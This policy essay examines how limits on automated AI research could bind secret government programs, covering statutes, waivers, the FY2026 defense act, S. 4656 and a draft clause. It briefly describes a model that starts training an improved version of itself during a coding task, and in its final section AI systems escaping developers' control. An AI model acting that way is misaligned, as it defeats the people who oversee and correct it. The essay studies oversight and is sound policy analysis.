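# Oversight mechanisms that could extend AI research limits to classified programs

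## What it takes for an AI research limit to bind a classified program

Automated AI research means AI systems designing, training and testing more capable AI systems with little or no human direction. A research limit is a rule that forbids some of that work, caps it or requires permission for it. People who favour such limits worry that once each model builds the next, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can test them. The public argument is mostly about private companies, since they make the leading models. But governments also run research programs, and some are classified, meaning that their existence, content or budget is secret by law. A government could enforce a limit on its companies while continuing the same work in secret.

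Many of the tools for extending AI research limits to classified programs are old. Legislatures have committees that oversee intelligence agencies and the military, agencies have inspectors general who audit and investigate them from within, and some review boards have members with security clearances. Statutes can cover government developers as well as private ones, and countries can make agreements with each other. Much of the public record on how well these tools work comes from the United States and from nuclear, biological and intelligence programs.

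### What the limit restricts

Automation comes in degrees, which makes the rule hard to write. A researcher who asks a model for some training code and then reads it is still directing the research. But if a model picks the experiments, runs them, reads the results and settles the design of its successor, the person may contribute little beyond resources. Most laboratories would fall somewhere between these cases, so whoever writes the rule has to choose a cutoff. It seems sensible to base it on whether a person or a model decides what to try next, though others would draw the line elsewhere.

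The simplest limit bans every developer from letting AI systems do the research past the chosen point. Whether the ban works depends on how it defines research done by AI, because a laboratory could try to escape it by keeping one employee who signs off on decisions that nobody has really examined.

A compute threshold restricts only work above a certain size. Compute here is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and for a standard language model a common approximation is

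C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An overseer can estimate this figure from the number of chips and how long they ran, without understanding the model at all. But a threshold for single runs misses a lot. An automated researcher may carry out thousands of small experiments that each stay under the line. And a laboratory that starts from a company's finished model may need little compute of its own, because the company has already spent most of it.

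A capability threshold depends instead on test results, such as whether a model can complete research tasks that take a skilled person a week. This is closer to what people worry about, but in a classified program the developer may be the one running the tests.

Under a licensing system, the research is unlawful until an official approves it, so the developer has to apply before starting, and the official can attach conditions. For a classified program, the official needs a security clearance and probably also needs to work outside the developer's chain of command.

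The mildest form of limit is a duty to keep humans in charge. Research may continue as long as people choose its aims, approve the large runs and can halt them. If the duty is worded vaguely, a secret laboratory would be left to judge its own compliance. The Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, for example, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, points out that the directive gives no guidance on what is appropriate or who defines it.

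### Why a limit on companies may not be enough

A limit on companies alone may fail because the work can move to the government. A government could still hire the engineers and buy the chips and models that companies may no longer use for automated research, and a state that fears a rival has more reason to do so once its own companies have stopped. Agencies get their best models from companies, so slowing the companies also slows the state, but only while the state just uses what it buys. A government with a model good enough to do AI research, enough chips and some competent staff could continue the research by itself. Foreign governments would also have little reason to respect a limit if they expected the other side to evade it in secret.

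### A hypothetical laboratory, and four questions

Suppose a law requires private firms to get a permit before they let an AI system design and train a successor above a set amount of compute. A defense laboratory licenses a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) from a company and copies it onto an isolated network in a classified data center. The laboratory then uses the model to design and train a successor, with far more compute than a private firm could use without a permit. The company doesn't know what the laboratory is doing with the model.

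A classified program could exceed a research limit without anyone acting in bad faith. The laboratory's director may sincerely believe that an adversary is doing the same research, and the agency's lawyers may have concluded that the law covers only firms.

Any mechanism that claims to bind this laboratory has to answer four questions.

1. Does the rule apply? The law has to cover government developers, and it has to do so without an exemption or a waiver (a power that lets a named official set the rule aside) big enough to swallow it.
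2. Does the overseer learn of the program? A committee or inspector can't ask about a project that nobody has mentioned to them.
3. Can the overseer judge what it sees? A briefing on "advanced model development" could describe routine engineering or a system that is designing its own replacement.
4. Can anyone stop the work? Someone has to be able to cut off the money, refuse the permission, order a halt or take the matter to court, and do it before the successor exists.

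If any one of these conditions is not met, the limit does not bind the laboratory. A committee that controls the entire budget cannot stop a project it has never heard of, and a skilled technical reviewer with no power to halt work can only report concerns. Timing deserves more attention than it usually gets. If a training run takes a few months and the overseer learns of it from an annual report, the run may be over before the report arrives.

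### Who may know about a secret program

How hard it is to learn about the laboratory depends on how secret it is. The United States ordinarily classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much damage disclosure would do. To read classified material, a person must have a clearance at the right level and need the material for their job. Members of Congress get access by virtue of the office they hold, but their staff need clearances. If the laboratory's work were top secret with no further restrictions, the relevant committees could read about it in the classified annex, which is the classified part of a budget or authorization law or its accompanying report.

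Even someone with a top secret clearance can't see material from a special access program until the program's managers admit them. Congress has required the Secretary of Defense to report on these programs by March 1 each year. Under the 2017 text in Justia's *Special access programs*, the report briefly describes each program and its major milestones and gives its actual cost in earlier years. A new program can't begin until 30 days after the defense committees are notified. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119* lists these committees as the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees of both chambers and their defense subcommittees.

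This gives the committees a chance to catch the laboratory early, but a "brief description" can omit a lot. A line about improving decision support for commanders could be accurate without revealing whether people or AI systems are doing the research.

The next tier up is the waived program. The Secretary may omit information from the reports, case by case, after determining that including it would harm national security. According to the statute's text on CustomsMobile in August 2026, the Secretary must then give the omitted information and a justification to the chairman and ranking minority member of each defense committee. That is eight lawmakers for the four full committees, or twelve with the leaders of the two appropriations subcommittees on defense. Officials generally brief them orally.

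The waiver clause covers the contents of reports. It doesn't mention the 30-day notice, so on a plain reading the Defense Department owes notice even when it plans to use the waiver. The rule is looser at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Its Administrator may waive the notice and the wait, according to the official text at GovInfo, and inform only the chairmen and ranking members. So which agency runs a laboratory could determine whether full committees hear of a project before it starts.

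A separate provision covers special access programs elsewhere in the government, but its definitions, also at GovInfo, exclude the intelligence agencies. The Defense Department also uses alternative compensatory control measures, which are extra protections for sensitive information outside a formal special access program. These measures have their own notice-and-wait rule, with its own exceptions, in GovInfo's text. If a research limit named special access programs but omitted these measures, the laboratory could easily avoid the limit by placing its work under them instead.

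A covert action is a secret operation abroad whose sponsorship the government means to hide, and US law requires a written finding by the president for it. The president normally reports the finding to the two intelligence committees, but in extraordinary circumstances may tell only eight congressional leaders. Training a model in a domestic data center wouldn't ordinarily count as covert action, because the category concerns influence on conditions abroad, but using the model to sabotage a foreign laboratory might. The president would then have to report a finding about the sabotage to Congress, but it's not obvious that anyone would have to explain how the model was developed.

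### The double black box

An overseer that finds out about the laboratory still has to make sense of what is there. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, which outlines her book of the same name, the law professor Ashley Deeks describes this problem as one black box inside another. The outer box is the secrecy around national security decisions. Classification keeps most people out, Congress has few staff and limited expertise, and the courts largely defer to the executive. The inner box is the AI system, because users and even programmers generally can't tell how it reached a given recommendation.

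Deeks argues in Just Security, without accusing officials of bad faith, that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, and that outsiders with different missions help correct both. AI makes the outsiders' job harder because they have to work out whether a tool complies with the law, how good its predictions are, and who is at fault when it errs.

According to Patel's review of Deeks's book, government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially when private contractors train it. Legislators may not know whether an AI tool produced an intelligence report or why an autonomous weapon failed, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Patel also raises a problem with Deeks's main proposal, a statute for high-risk national security AI modeled on covert action law. That law's notice requirements assume separate, identifiable actions, but an AI system may run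 in the background all day.

That objection applies more strongly to research than to most uses of AI. Unlike a covert operation, automated research may never have a specific moment of approval. A model might begin by fixing bugs, then take over the choice of experiments, and after some months be doing most of the design work without anyone having decided that it should. A rule that requires notice when automated research starts therefore needs to define the start by an observable event, such as a model gaining permission to launch its own training runs.

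Deeks's examples are mostly about the use of AI, such as computer vision that searches drone footage for threats. The AI itself, Deeks's inner box, would be harder to understand in the hypothetical laboratory, because the product is another model and the reasons for its design may lie in the outputs of the model that built it. The laboratory's own staff might be unable to explain the design well, even to an inspector with full clearance.

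Some limits can still be enforced, and what the overseer has to understand depends largely on the type of limit. An inspector with access to the data center could check a compute threshold by counting chips and reading power and usage logs, so the model's opacity hardly matters for that check. A duty to keep humans in charge requires records of who approved which run, and some evidence that they understood it. A capability threshold requires tests on the model itself, so opacity is the greatest obstacle to enforcing this type of limit.

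### What the public knows in late 2026

News stories about "military AI" often fail to distinguish using AI from developing it. An agency uses AI when it runs a finished model on a task, and develops AI when it trains a new model or further trains an existing one. Automated AI research is development in which AI systems do most of the work, so an agency could use AI everywhere without doing any automated AI research.

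The 2026 reporting on US agencies is mostly about their use of AI and their efforts to get the hardware for it. In May, a New York Times story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for advanced chips for the spy agencies. Officials feared that a shortage was leaving the agencies behind in testing and deploying new models. The agencies run these models on networks with no connection to the public internet, and the chips they lack are Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors, which need large power supplies and liquid cooling. Congress still had to approve the money. Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence* adds that even with prompt approval, Amazon's cloud business and other suppliers would take a long time to build suitable classified facilities.

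A large order of chips for a classified data center matters for a research limit even if every official involved plans only to use AI models, because the chips that run models for analysts can also be used for training. An overseer who sees the order learns that development is possible there, but would need usage records to know whether it is happening.

The agencies rely on companies for the models themselves. The Pentagon labelled the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to release its technology for "any lawful use", but the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was still likely to keep its access. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, the White House chief of staff personally approved this, and Anthropic's Mythos model was supposedly the only short-term fix for the NSA's classified networks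 because it also runs on older chips. The contract under negotiation would bar the NSA from using the model on Americans' data, Key4biz reports, and the White House hoped to use it as a template for other companies.

A contract of that sort could in principle also forbid automated AI research. It would be strange for a private seller to restrain a secret agency, and the seller might have no way to verify compliance on an isolated network. Patel doubts that technology companies will act as a check at all, given how hard they have pushed for AI in national security.

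Official policy is drawing the agencies and companies closer. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* that a presidential memo in June directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. By August, the NSA had a key role in the government's voluntary model-testing program and wanted access to all models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Testing gives an agency staff who know how the best models behave, though it is not the same as building a model.

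None of this reporting shows a government program that automates AI research, but it can't rule one out either. The stories are about chips, contracts and access, and a program like the hypothetical laboratory would be deliberately kept secret.

The newest federal body in this area, the "Super Intelligence Force", has so far concentrated on companies. President Trump announced it on October 4, 2026, and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI, and the force will operate as a task force, not a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. It has 120 days to report to the president, until about February 1, 2027.

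The White House has released little detail, so this paragraph relies on press accounts of the charter. The report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter also proposes a study of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that officials expect industry to remain the primary manager of risk and that the force's work may continue past the 120 days. These accounts mention no review of the government's own model development.

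The membership makes such a review somewhat unlikely. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. One of his three vice chairs is Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is a member. These officials are better placed than most overseers to learn of a secret training project, but they are also among the people most likely to have sponsored it.

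Clayton's remarks have been about private developers. On October 17 he described the government as "the cop on the beat" and made incident reporting by AI companies a central priority, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. On December 3 members of the task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord in September. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A defense laboratory that licensed a model from one of these companies would not itself have made those commitments.

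## Which AI laws cover government developers and which exempt them

Statutes and directives can bind the government, unlike the companies' voluntary White House accord, but many of them don't cover secret research. Some exempt military and intelligence work outright. Others cover government agencies but impose duties only when an AI system is sold or used, not when it is trained. The hypothetical laboratory may never deploy the model it builds, so the point at which a duty begins matters as much as any exemption.

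### Europe

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work. A contractor that builds a system for a defense ministry therefore gets the same exemption as the ministry. The main limit is that the purpose must be exclusive, so if the ministry later passes the system to the police, the Act applies to that use.

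The EU AI Act could hardly have avoided the national security exemption in Article 2(3), because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. France would have to make any rule for a secret French laboratory. Deleting Article 2(3) probably wouldn't bring that laboratory under the Act anyway. The Act also excludes research, testing and development on a system before it is placed on the market or put into service, and its duties for general-purpose models apply only to providers that place those models on the EU market. A laboratory that keeps its successor model on an isolated network has not placed it on the market or put it into service.

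The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Unlike many AI laws, it is aimed at governments. Each party must apply it to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working for them. Under Article 3, however, a party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The same article excludes defense altogether: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

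So a government could choose to apply the treaty to an intelligence agency's laboratory, but the treaty doesn't cover military laboratories at all. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. One could argue that a sufficiently dangerous training run falls under that exception, but a government that wanted to carry it out would be unlikely to agree.

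### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, places duties on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier calculation, at 1.2 × 10²⁶, would exceed that threshold. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework and assessing catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models, apply only to large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A defense laboratory has no revenue, so these duties would not apply to it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government".

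The internal-use duty applies to a model before its public release, which is when automated research would happen. California has shown that a legislature can impose such a duty on companies, but it did not impose one on the government.

New York's RAISE Act targets large private developers. Illinois has passed an AI safety bill, S.B. 315, which ML Strategies cites as a sign that state-level AI governance is still expanding. Some state laws include an express exemption. For example, a California law on disclosing training data exempts systems developed for national security, military or defense purposes, according to The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*.

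A state can't regulate a federal laboratory unless Congress clearly allows it, even if the state's AI law covers government developers. Under the Constitution federal law is supreme, and the Supreme Court has held since the nineteenth century that states may not control federal operations. The Court applied this rule strictly in *Hancock v. Train* (1976). Congress had told federal facilities to comply with state air pollution requirements, but when Kentucky asked Army bases and other federal installations to get state permits, the Court ruled that Congress had not authorized the permits clearly enough. A state permit for automated AI research would face the same objection, and Congress hasn't passed even a general instruction that federal laboratories follow state AI rules.

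States have more room to regulate contractors, provided they treat contractors like everyone else. A state might require a company to report how it uses its own models in its own buildings, even if the company also works for the Pentagon. The state would have a much weaker claim to authority over a government-owned data center where the company's staff only operate the machines.

Even a federal law, which can bind government developers, may not cover them. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require large frontier developers to publish risk reports and hire licensed outside auditors. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it defines those developers as ones with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue test is presumably meant to spare small companies, but it would also exclude government laboratories of any size.

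### Presidential directives

The White House budget office tells civilian agencies how to manage AI. Its April 2025 guidance, like the 2024 version, does not cover AI that is a "component of a National Security System". That legal category includes computer systems for intelligence, codebreaking, command of military forces, weapons and classified information. The laboratory's isolated network would almost certainly qualify, so the budget office's rules on testing and human oversight would not apply to it.

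President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum was meant to cover the systems that the civilian guidance left out. A companion framework banned some uses of AI, such as removing human involvement from decisions to use nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments, testing and human oversight for other high-impact uses. An agency's chief AI officer could waive some of these required practices. The framework mostly sorted AI by use, so a laboratory could develop a more capable model without choosing a restricted use for it.

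President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), dated June 5, 2026, favors faster adoption of AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes two of its orders. Defense and intelligence agencies had 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. The Secretary of Defense had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the autonomous weapons policy, and must now review it every year. Neither order limits how an agency develops a model. Both deadlines had passed by early October.

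Presidential directives are an attractive way to bind secret programs because they can apply to every executive agency at once and can themselves be classified. But a president can change them without asking Congress, and may do so in secret. A limit meant to hold even when the government finds it inconvenient probably has to be a statute.

### The defense act for fiscal year 2026

Congress regulates the Defense Department's AI mostly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Its Section 1532 forbids the department to use or acquire AI from DeepSeek and certain other foreign sources, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Secretary may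 waive the ban case by case for certain reasons, including research.

Section 1533 comes closer to a system of model oversight. It creates a team, led by the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, to write a common framework for assessing AI models. The Secretary must then assess every "major artificial intelligence system" under that framework (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, 2025, in AGORA, the Emerging Technology Observatory's database of AI laws).

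A system counts as major only if it is part of a sensitive information system or materially affects one, has at least 500 users in the department each year, and supports military operations or other departmental functions. The definition excludes any system used solely for research, development, testing or evaluation that has not gone into operational use. A research model used by a laboratory's 40 researchers would have too few users to qualify, and the research exclusion would still apply if it had 5,000.

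Basumallik and colleagues point out that these exclusions "arguably represent the frontier" of the department's own AI work, where the stakes may be highest and monitoring hardest. That seems right. The number of users doesn't indicate the risk of automated research, because one small team could direct thousands of AI agents. A threshold of 500 users makes sense for office software, where more users mean more people who could be harmed.

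The section 1533 team must also develop "governance structures" for the development and testing of models, regardless of how many users a model has. The team could use that duty to write rules for research. But the team's statutory purpose includes enabling rapid development, and Congress didn't define "governance structures" or require any particular rule. The timetable is also slow, with the framework due on June 1, 2027, and the assessments on January 1, 2028. Congress gets a briefing within 30 days of each milestone, and members can use these briefings to ask about the excluded systems.

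Section 1535 concerns the kind of model the laboratory would build. It creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior defense officials to write policy on systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that approach artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Lawfare, the law doesn't define AGI, although an earlier version described it as potentially matching or exceeding human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The committee must also propose guardrails to maintain human decision making "to the extent practical".

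ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires the steering committee's report to reach the congressional defense committees by January 31, 2027, and requires the department to publish the unclassified part. A classified annex could discuss secret programs. The steering committee cannot license or halt projects, and it expires at the end of 2027.

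Basumallik and colleagues are unsure how much to expect of the group. The law gives it no dedicated staff or budget and requires only one meeting every three months, so it might meet three or four times before reporting. As of June 30, 2026, they had found no public sign that the department had set it up by the April deadline, though the department didn't have to announce it. Senator Jim Banks had asked in March for a staff briefing on the plans. But the group's members include the officials in charge of defense research and intelligence, who may well know about a secret training project. If the January report doesn't mention models that develop other models, it would be hard to explain the omission by saying the members didn't know about them.

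Directive 3000.09 normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary may waive the process for an urgent military need. Section 1061 requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the notice must give the reason for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon. The notice must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary.

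The laboratory's successor model isn't a weapon, so neither the directive nor the notice applies. The directive's approval requirement is still worth copying because it applies before development, when a research limit has to operate. The notice comes after the fact, which would be too late. Basumallik and colleagues also suggest requiring the department to tell Congress when a waiver outlasts its expected duration, since an open-ended waiver could otherwise continue unnoticed for years.

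For the intelligence agencies, section 6603 extends existing AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available models that the agencies host in classified environments. It also calls for testing standards proportionate to risk. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* lists translation and object recognition among the common uses to test, and it requires a secure environment where agencies can test models before acquiring them. These provisions would apply to a model that an intelligence laboratory licenses, but they were not written to govern whether that model may then design another one.

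Other parts of the act encourage government development. Section 1534 sets up a task force to spread AI "sandboxes", isolated computing environments for experimentation, training and development. Section 224 lets the Secretary establish institutes for foundational AI research, according to ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. Both provisions have legitimate uses, such as trying new tools in a sandbox, but an isolated environment full of AI tools and chips is also what the hypothetical laboratory needs. Section 1533 wouldn't require an assessment of a system that stayed inside such an environment.

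### S. 4656 and the moment of deployment

On June 2, 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). The bill went to the Armed Services Committee. It is stricter than anything in the 2026 act, but it can still miss research.

The bill would class some AI applications as "high-consequence", including autonomous weapons, support for lethal targeting, and cyber operations with effects outside the department's own systems. An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve each application in writing. The official would first have to confirm that the application had undergone realistic testing and legal review, and that it had usable logs and clear shutdown procedures. The Secretary would notify the Armed Services Committees 15 days before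 the first deployment of each category of application, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

These requirements all depend on "operational deployment", which the bill defines as use in a real mission or other military activity, excluding "testing, training, evaluation, or experimentation conducted in a controlled environment". The laboratory's whole project falls under that exclusion. The Secretary could add automated research to the high-consequence list, since the bill allows new categories that pose a material risk of "strategic surprise", but the approval and notice would still be required only when someone deployed the finished model.

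The bill's incident-reporting rules would require companies that supply designated frontier models to the department to report certain "materially concerning" model behavior within seven days. This includes "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems". The Secretary would then have seven days to notify the Armed Services Committees, and the same deadline would apply to incidents the department discovers itself. Congress could therefore hear about an incident within two weeks, far sooner than through an annual report.

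The bill would probably require the department to tell Congress about unplanned automation of AI research, but not about automation the department planned. If staff at the laboratory gave the licensed model a coding task and found that it had begun training an improved version of itself, the department would have discovered the behavior and would have to report it. If the director ordered the model to do the same thing, the department would probably not have to report it, because the definition covers only behavior "not previously disclosed to the Department" and the department would already know what it had ordered. A company that described the model's research skills when it sold the model has arguably disclosed them too.

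The reports also have a limited audience. Inside the department, they go to the contracting officer, the technology and acquisition offices, the NSA's AI security center and Cyber Command, but the inspector general isn't mentioned. Another clause says the reporting section doesn't require disclosure in a way that is inconsistent with protecting classified information. Agency officials could read that as an instruction to use secure channels, though officials running a waived program might read it as permission to leave things out.

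Gillibrand's bill is much stricter on autonomous weapons. The department may not "develop, procure, field, or employ" an autonomous weapon unless it fits a listed exception, so the ban begins at development. To request a weapon that fits no exception, the Secretary must include a classified annex, and the department may field the weapon only after Congress passes a joint resolution naming it. Senate debate is limited to ten hours, and the authorization lapses after three years. This approach could be adapted for automated research with fairly few changes. The most important would be to require the vote before work starts instead of before fielding.

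### The unfinished act for fiscal year 2027

The next defense act could include such a rule if it passes. The House approved its version on July 22, 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports the vote as 219 to 206, while Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA* reports it as 216 to 212. Eight days before the House vote, a Senate motion to begin debate failed, 50 to 46. Democrats objected to the military action against Iran and the size of the budget.

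Then Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January, in the midterm elections. As of November 17, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine expected it to "get resolved at the same time" as the defense spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The outgoing Congress also faced a December 11 government shutdown deadline, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill*. If the outgoing Congress runs out of time, the new one will have to take up the subject again.

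The House version contains one provision that applies to research. It would set up a program to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, including those that arise in development and testing as well as in operation, so it covers research better than the approval rules in S. 4656 do. But because the program would track problems, it would not necessarily record a secret training run that went as planned. The other AI provisions that Basumallik and colleagues describe in the two chambers' drafts concern autonomous weapons, faster use of AI agents and competition among suppliers.

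The government may soon own much more AI hardware. The administration has requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The request was part of a $350 billion package with poor prospects in Congress, and the money could pay for running models as well as training them. Even a fraction of it would weaken the assumption that only companies can afford frontier development.

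### How to write a law that binds the government

Most regulatory laws restrict what a "person" may do, and American courts presume that this word excludes the government. The Supreme Court applied the presumption in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), when it held that a federal agency was not a "person" who could use a procedure for challenging patents. Context can overcome the presumption, as in *Nardone v. United States* (1937), where the Court read a ban on wiretapping by any "person" to include federal agents. A government laboratory could still reasonably argue that a limit on "persons" doesn't apply to it, and if the program is secret, a court might never hear the opposing argument.

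The remedy is to name the government in the law, as Congress did in the Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992. The act arose from Ohio's lawsuit against the Energy Department over hazardous waste at its uranium plant in Fernald, which was part of the nuclear weapons program. In April 1992 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly made federal agencies liable for fines for past violations, even though the waste laws required them to comply. The new act, passed that October, added every federal department and agency to the waste law's definition of "person" and expressly waived the government's immunity from fines and orders. It also gave the Energy Department three years before penalties applied to the storage of mixed radioactive waste, a concession that may have made the rest easier to accept.

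A 2024 bill on federal AI from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee used the definition of "agency" in section 3502 of title 44 of the US Code. That definition covers the military departments but excludes government-owned facilities that contractors operate, "including laboratories engaged in national defense research". Los Alamos and Livermore are both such facilities, so a research limit that copied the definition would exempt two of the likeliest sites for a secret AI laboratory.

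A law's coverage also depends on which activities it names. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* described its purposes in terms of the "design, development, acquisition, use, management, and oversight" of federal AI. A duty that covers "development" can apply while a model is still in training, but a duty limited to "use" may not.

Congress will probably want an exemption for emergencies, but an annual exemption can become permanent without any change to the law. The waste law lets the president exempt a federal facility for up to a year at a time when this is in the "paramount interest of the United States", and requires a yearly report to Congress on exemptions and the reasons for them. In 1995, after former workers had sued over toxic waste at the secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, President Clinton exempted the site from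 waste-law requirements that would disclose classified information. He and his successors George W. Bush and Barack Obama renewed the exemption year after year. It covered only disclosure, and the site still had to follow rules on handling waste.

A second way to reach classified programs is to place duties on their contractors. S. 4656 defines a covered contract to include agreements to develop, train, fine-tune, host or supply a model for the department, which would cover most of the companies that a laboratory needs. A contractor can refuse unlawful work, and it usually fears losing future contracts. A model's supplier may be unable to see into an isolated network, so a reporting duty should also cover the company that runs the data center, which could notice months of heavy computing.

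Presidents may resist parts of any such law on constitutional grounds. Trump (2025) wrote in *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* that he would interpret one budget provision so that it did not impair his ability to manage the executive branch.

### A clause for the hypothetical laboratory

In plain words, a clause that puts these techniques together might read as follows.

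1. Nobody may let an AI system choose and run the experiments that produce a successor model, above a set amount of compute, without a permit. The count includes all runs in the project and the compute that went into the starting model.
2. The rule binds companies, universities and every part of the federal government, including the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and government-owned laboratories that contractors operate. It applies at every level of classification and to work that an agency funds or directs abroad.
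3. The developer must have the permit before an AI system can launch training runs, whether or not anyone plans to deploy the result.
4. Only the president may waive the rule, in writing, for one named project and for no more than 180 days. The waiver takes effect after the responsible congressional committees receive it with the reasons. Renewing it requires an act of Congress.
5. No agency may spend money on work that lacks a permit or waiver. Every contract that supplies an agency with models or large amounts of computing must include the rule and a duty to report violations.

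The laboratory's lawyers could no longer conclude that the law covers only firms. Moving the project to a nuclear weapons laboratory or hiding it in a waived program wouldn't change its legal status. Counting the compute used to train the starting model, as California does when a developer modifies an earlier model, accounts for the head start the laboratory gets from the licensed model.

An employee who approves every proposal could still satisfy a law that uses the word "choose". A permit office could ask for the approval records. If the employee approved all 4,000 proposals, at an average of ten seconds each, the system was choosing. It would be better to write such a test into the law than to leave the question to be argued later.

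"Project" also needs a definition, or an agency could split the work among contractors to keep each one below the threshold. Work that shares staff, models, funding or purpose should count as one project. Someone also needs the power to lower the threshold as methods improve. If a laboratory could produce the same successor with a tenth of the compute, a fixed threshold would miss most of the dangerous work.

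An allied government could also train the successor with its own money and then share it. Item 2 would not cover this, because it applies only to research that an American agency funds or directs. A ban on accepting such a model would close the legal gap, but it would require an agency to refuse a capability that an ally already has. Congress seems very unlikely to insist on that in a crisis.

The clause doesn't identify the permit office, which would have to be outside the Defense Department and still have access to its most secret programs. Item 4 has a similar gap, because "the responsible committees" could mean the full committees or only the few leaders who are told about waived programs.

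Enforcement may be the weakest part. The Justice Department has long maintained that one executive agency can't sue another, since both answer to the president, and outsiders can hardly sue over a project that nobody has disclosed. Item 5 therefore cuts off funding. Federal officials who certify payments can be personally liable for unlawful ones, which gives them a reason to refuse. But they have to know that the project needed a permit, and the payment request for a secret program may show little more than a code name.

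## Arguments for exempting classified programs, and the replies

Congress has not limited automated AI research, so nobody has had to defend an exemption for classified programs. But officials and scholars have defended the premises such an exemption would need: that rivals won't stop, that oversight causes leaks and delay, that the Constitution leaves these matters to the president, and that agencies can control themselves.

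### If a rival won't stop

President Trump cited competition from rivals in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), writing that they were using military and intelligence AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight" and promising "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He did not mention automated research, but he allowed agencies to develop AI internally where commercial products don't suit their security or mission needs.

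Automated research makes this argument stronger. If each model speeds up work on the next, a rival that starts six months early might be years ahead before anyone notices. So the people who most expect runaway progress have the most reason to fear coming second. And states do cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its program.

The best reply concerns loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers never intended and they can no longer correct or stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who want a worldwide halt, make this case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, it doesn't matter which government owns the system. Security clearances don't make a model easier to control, and a secret laboratory has fewer outsiders to catch its mistakes.

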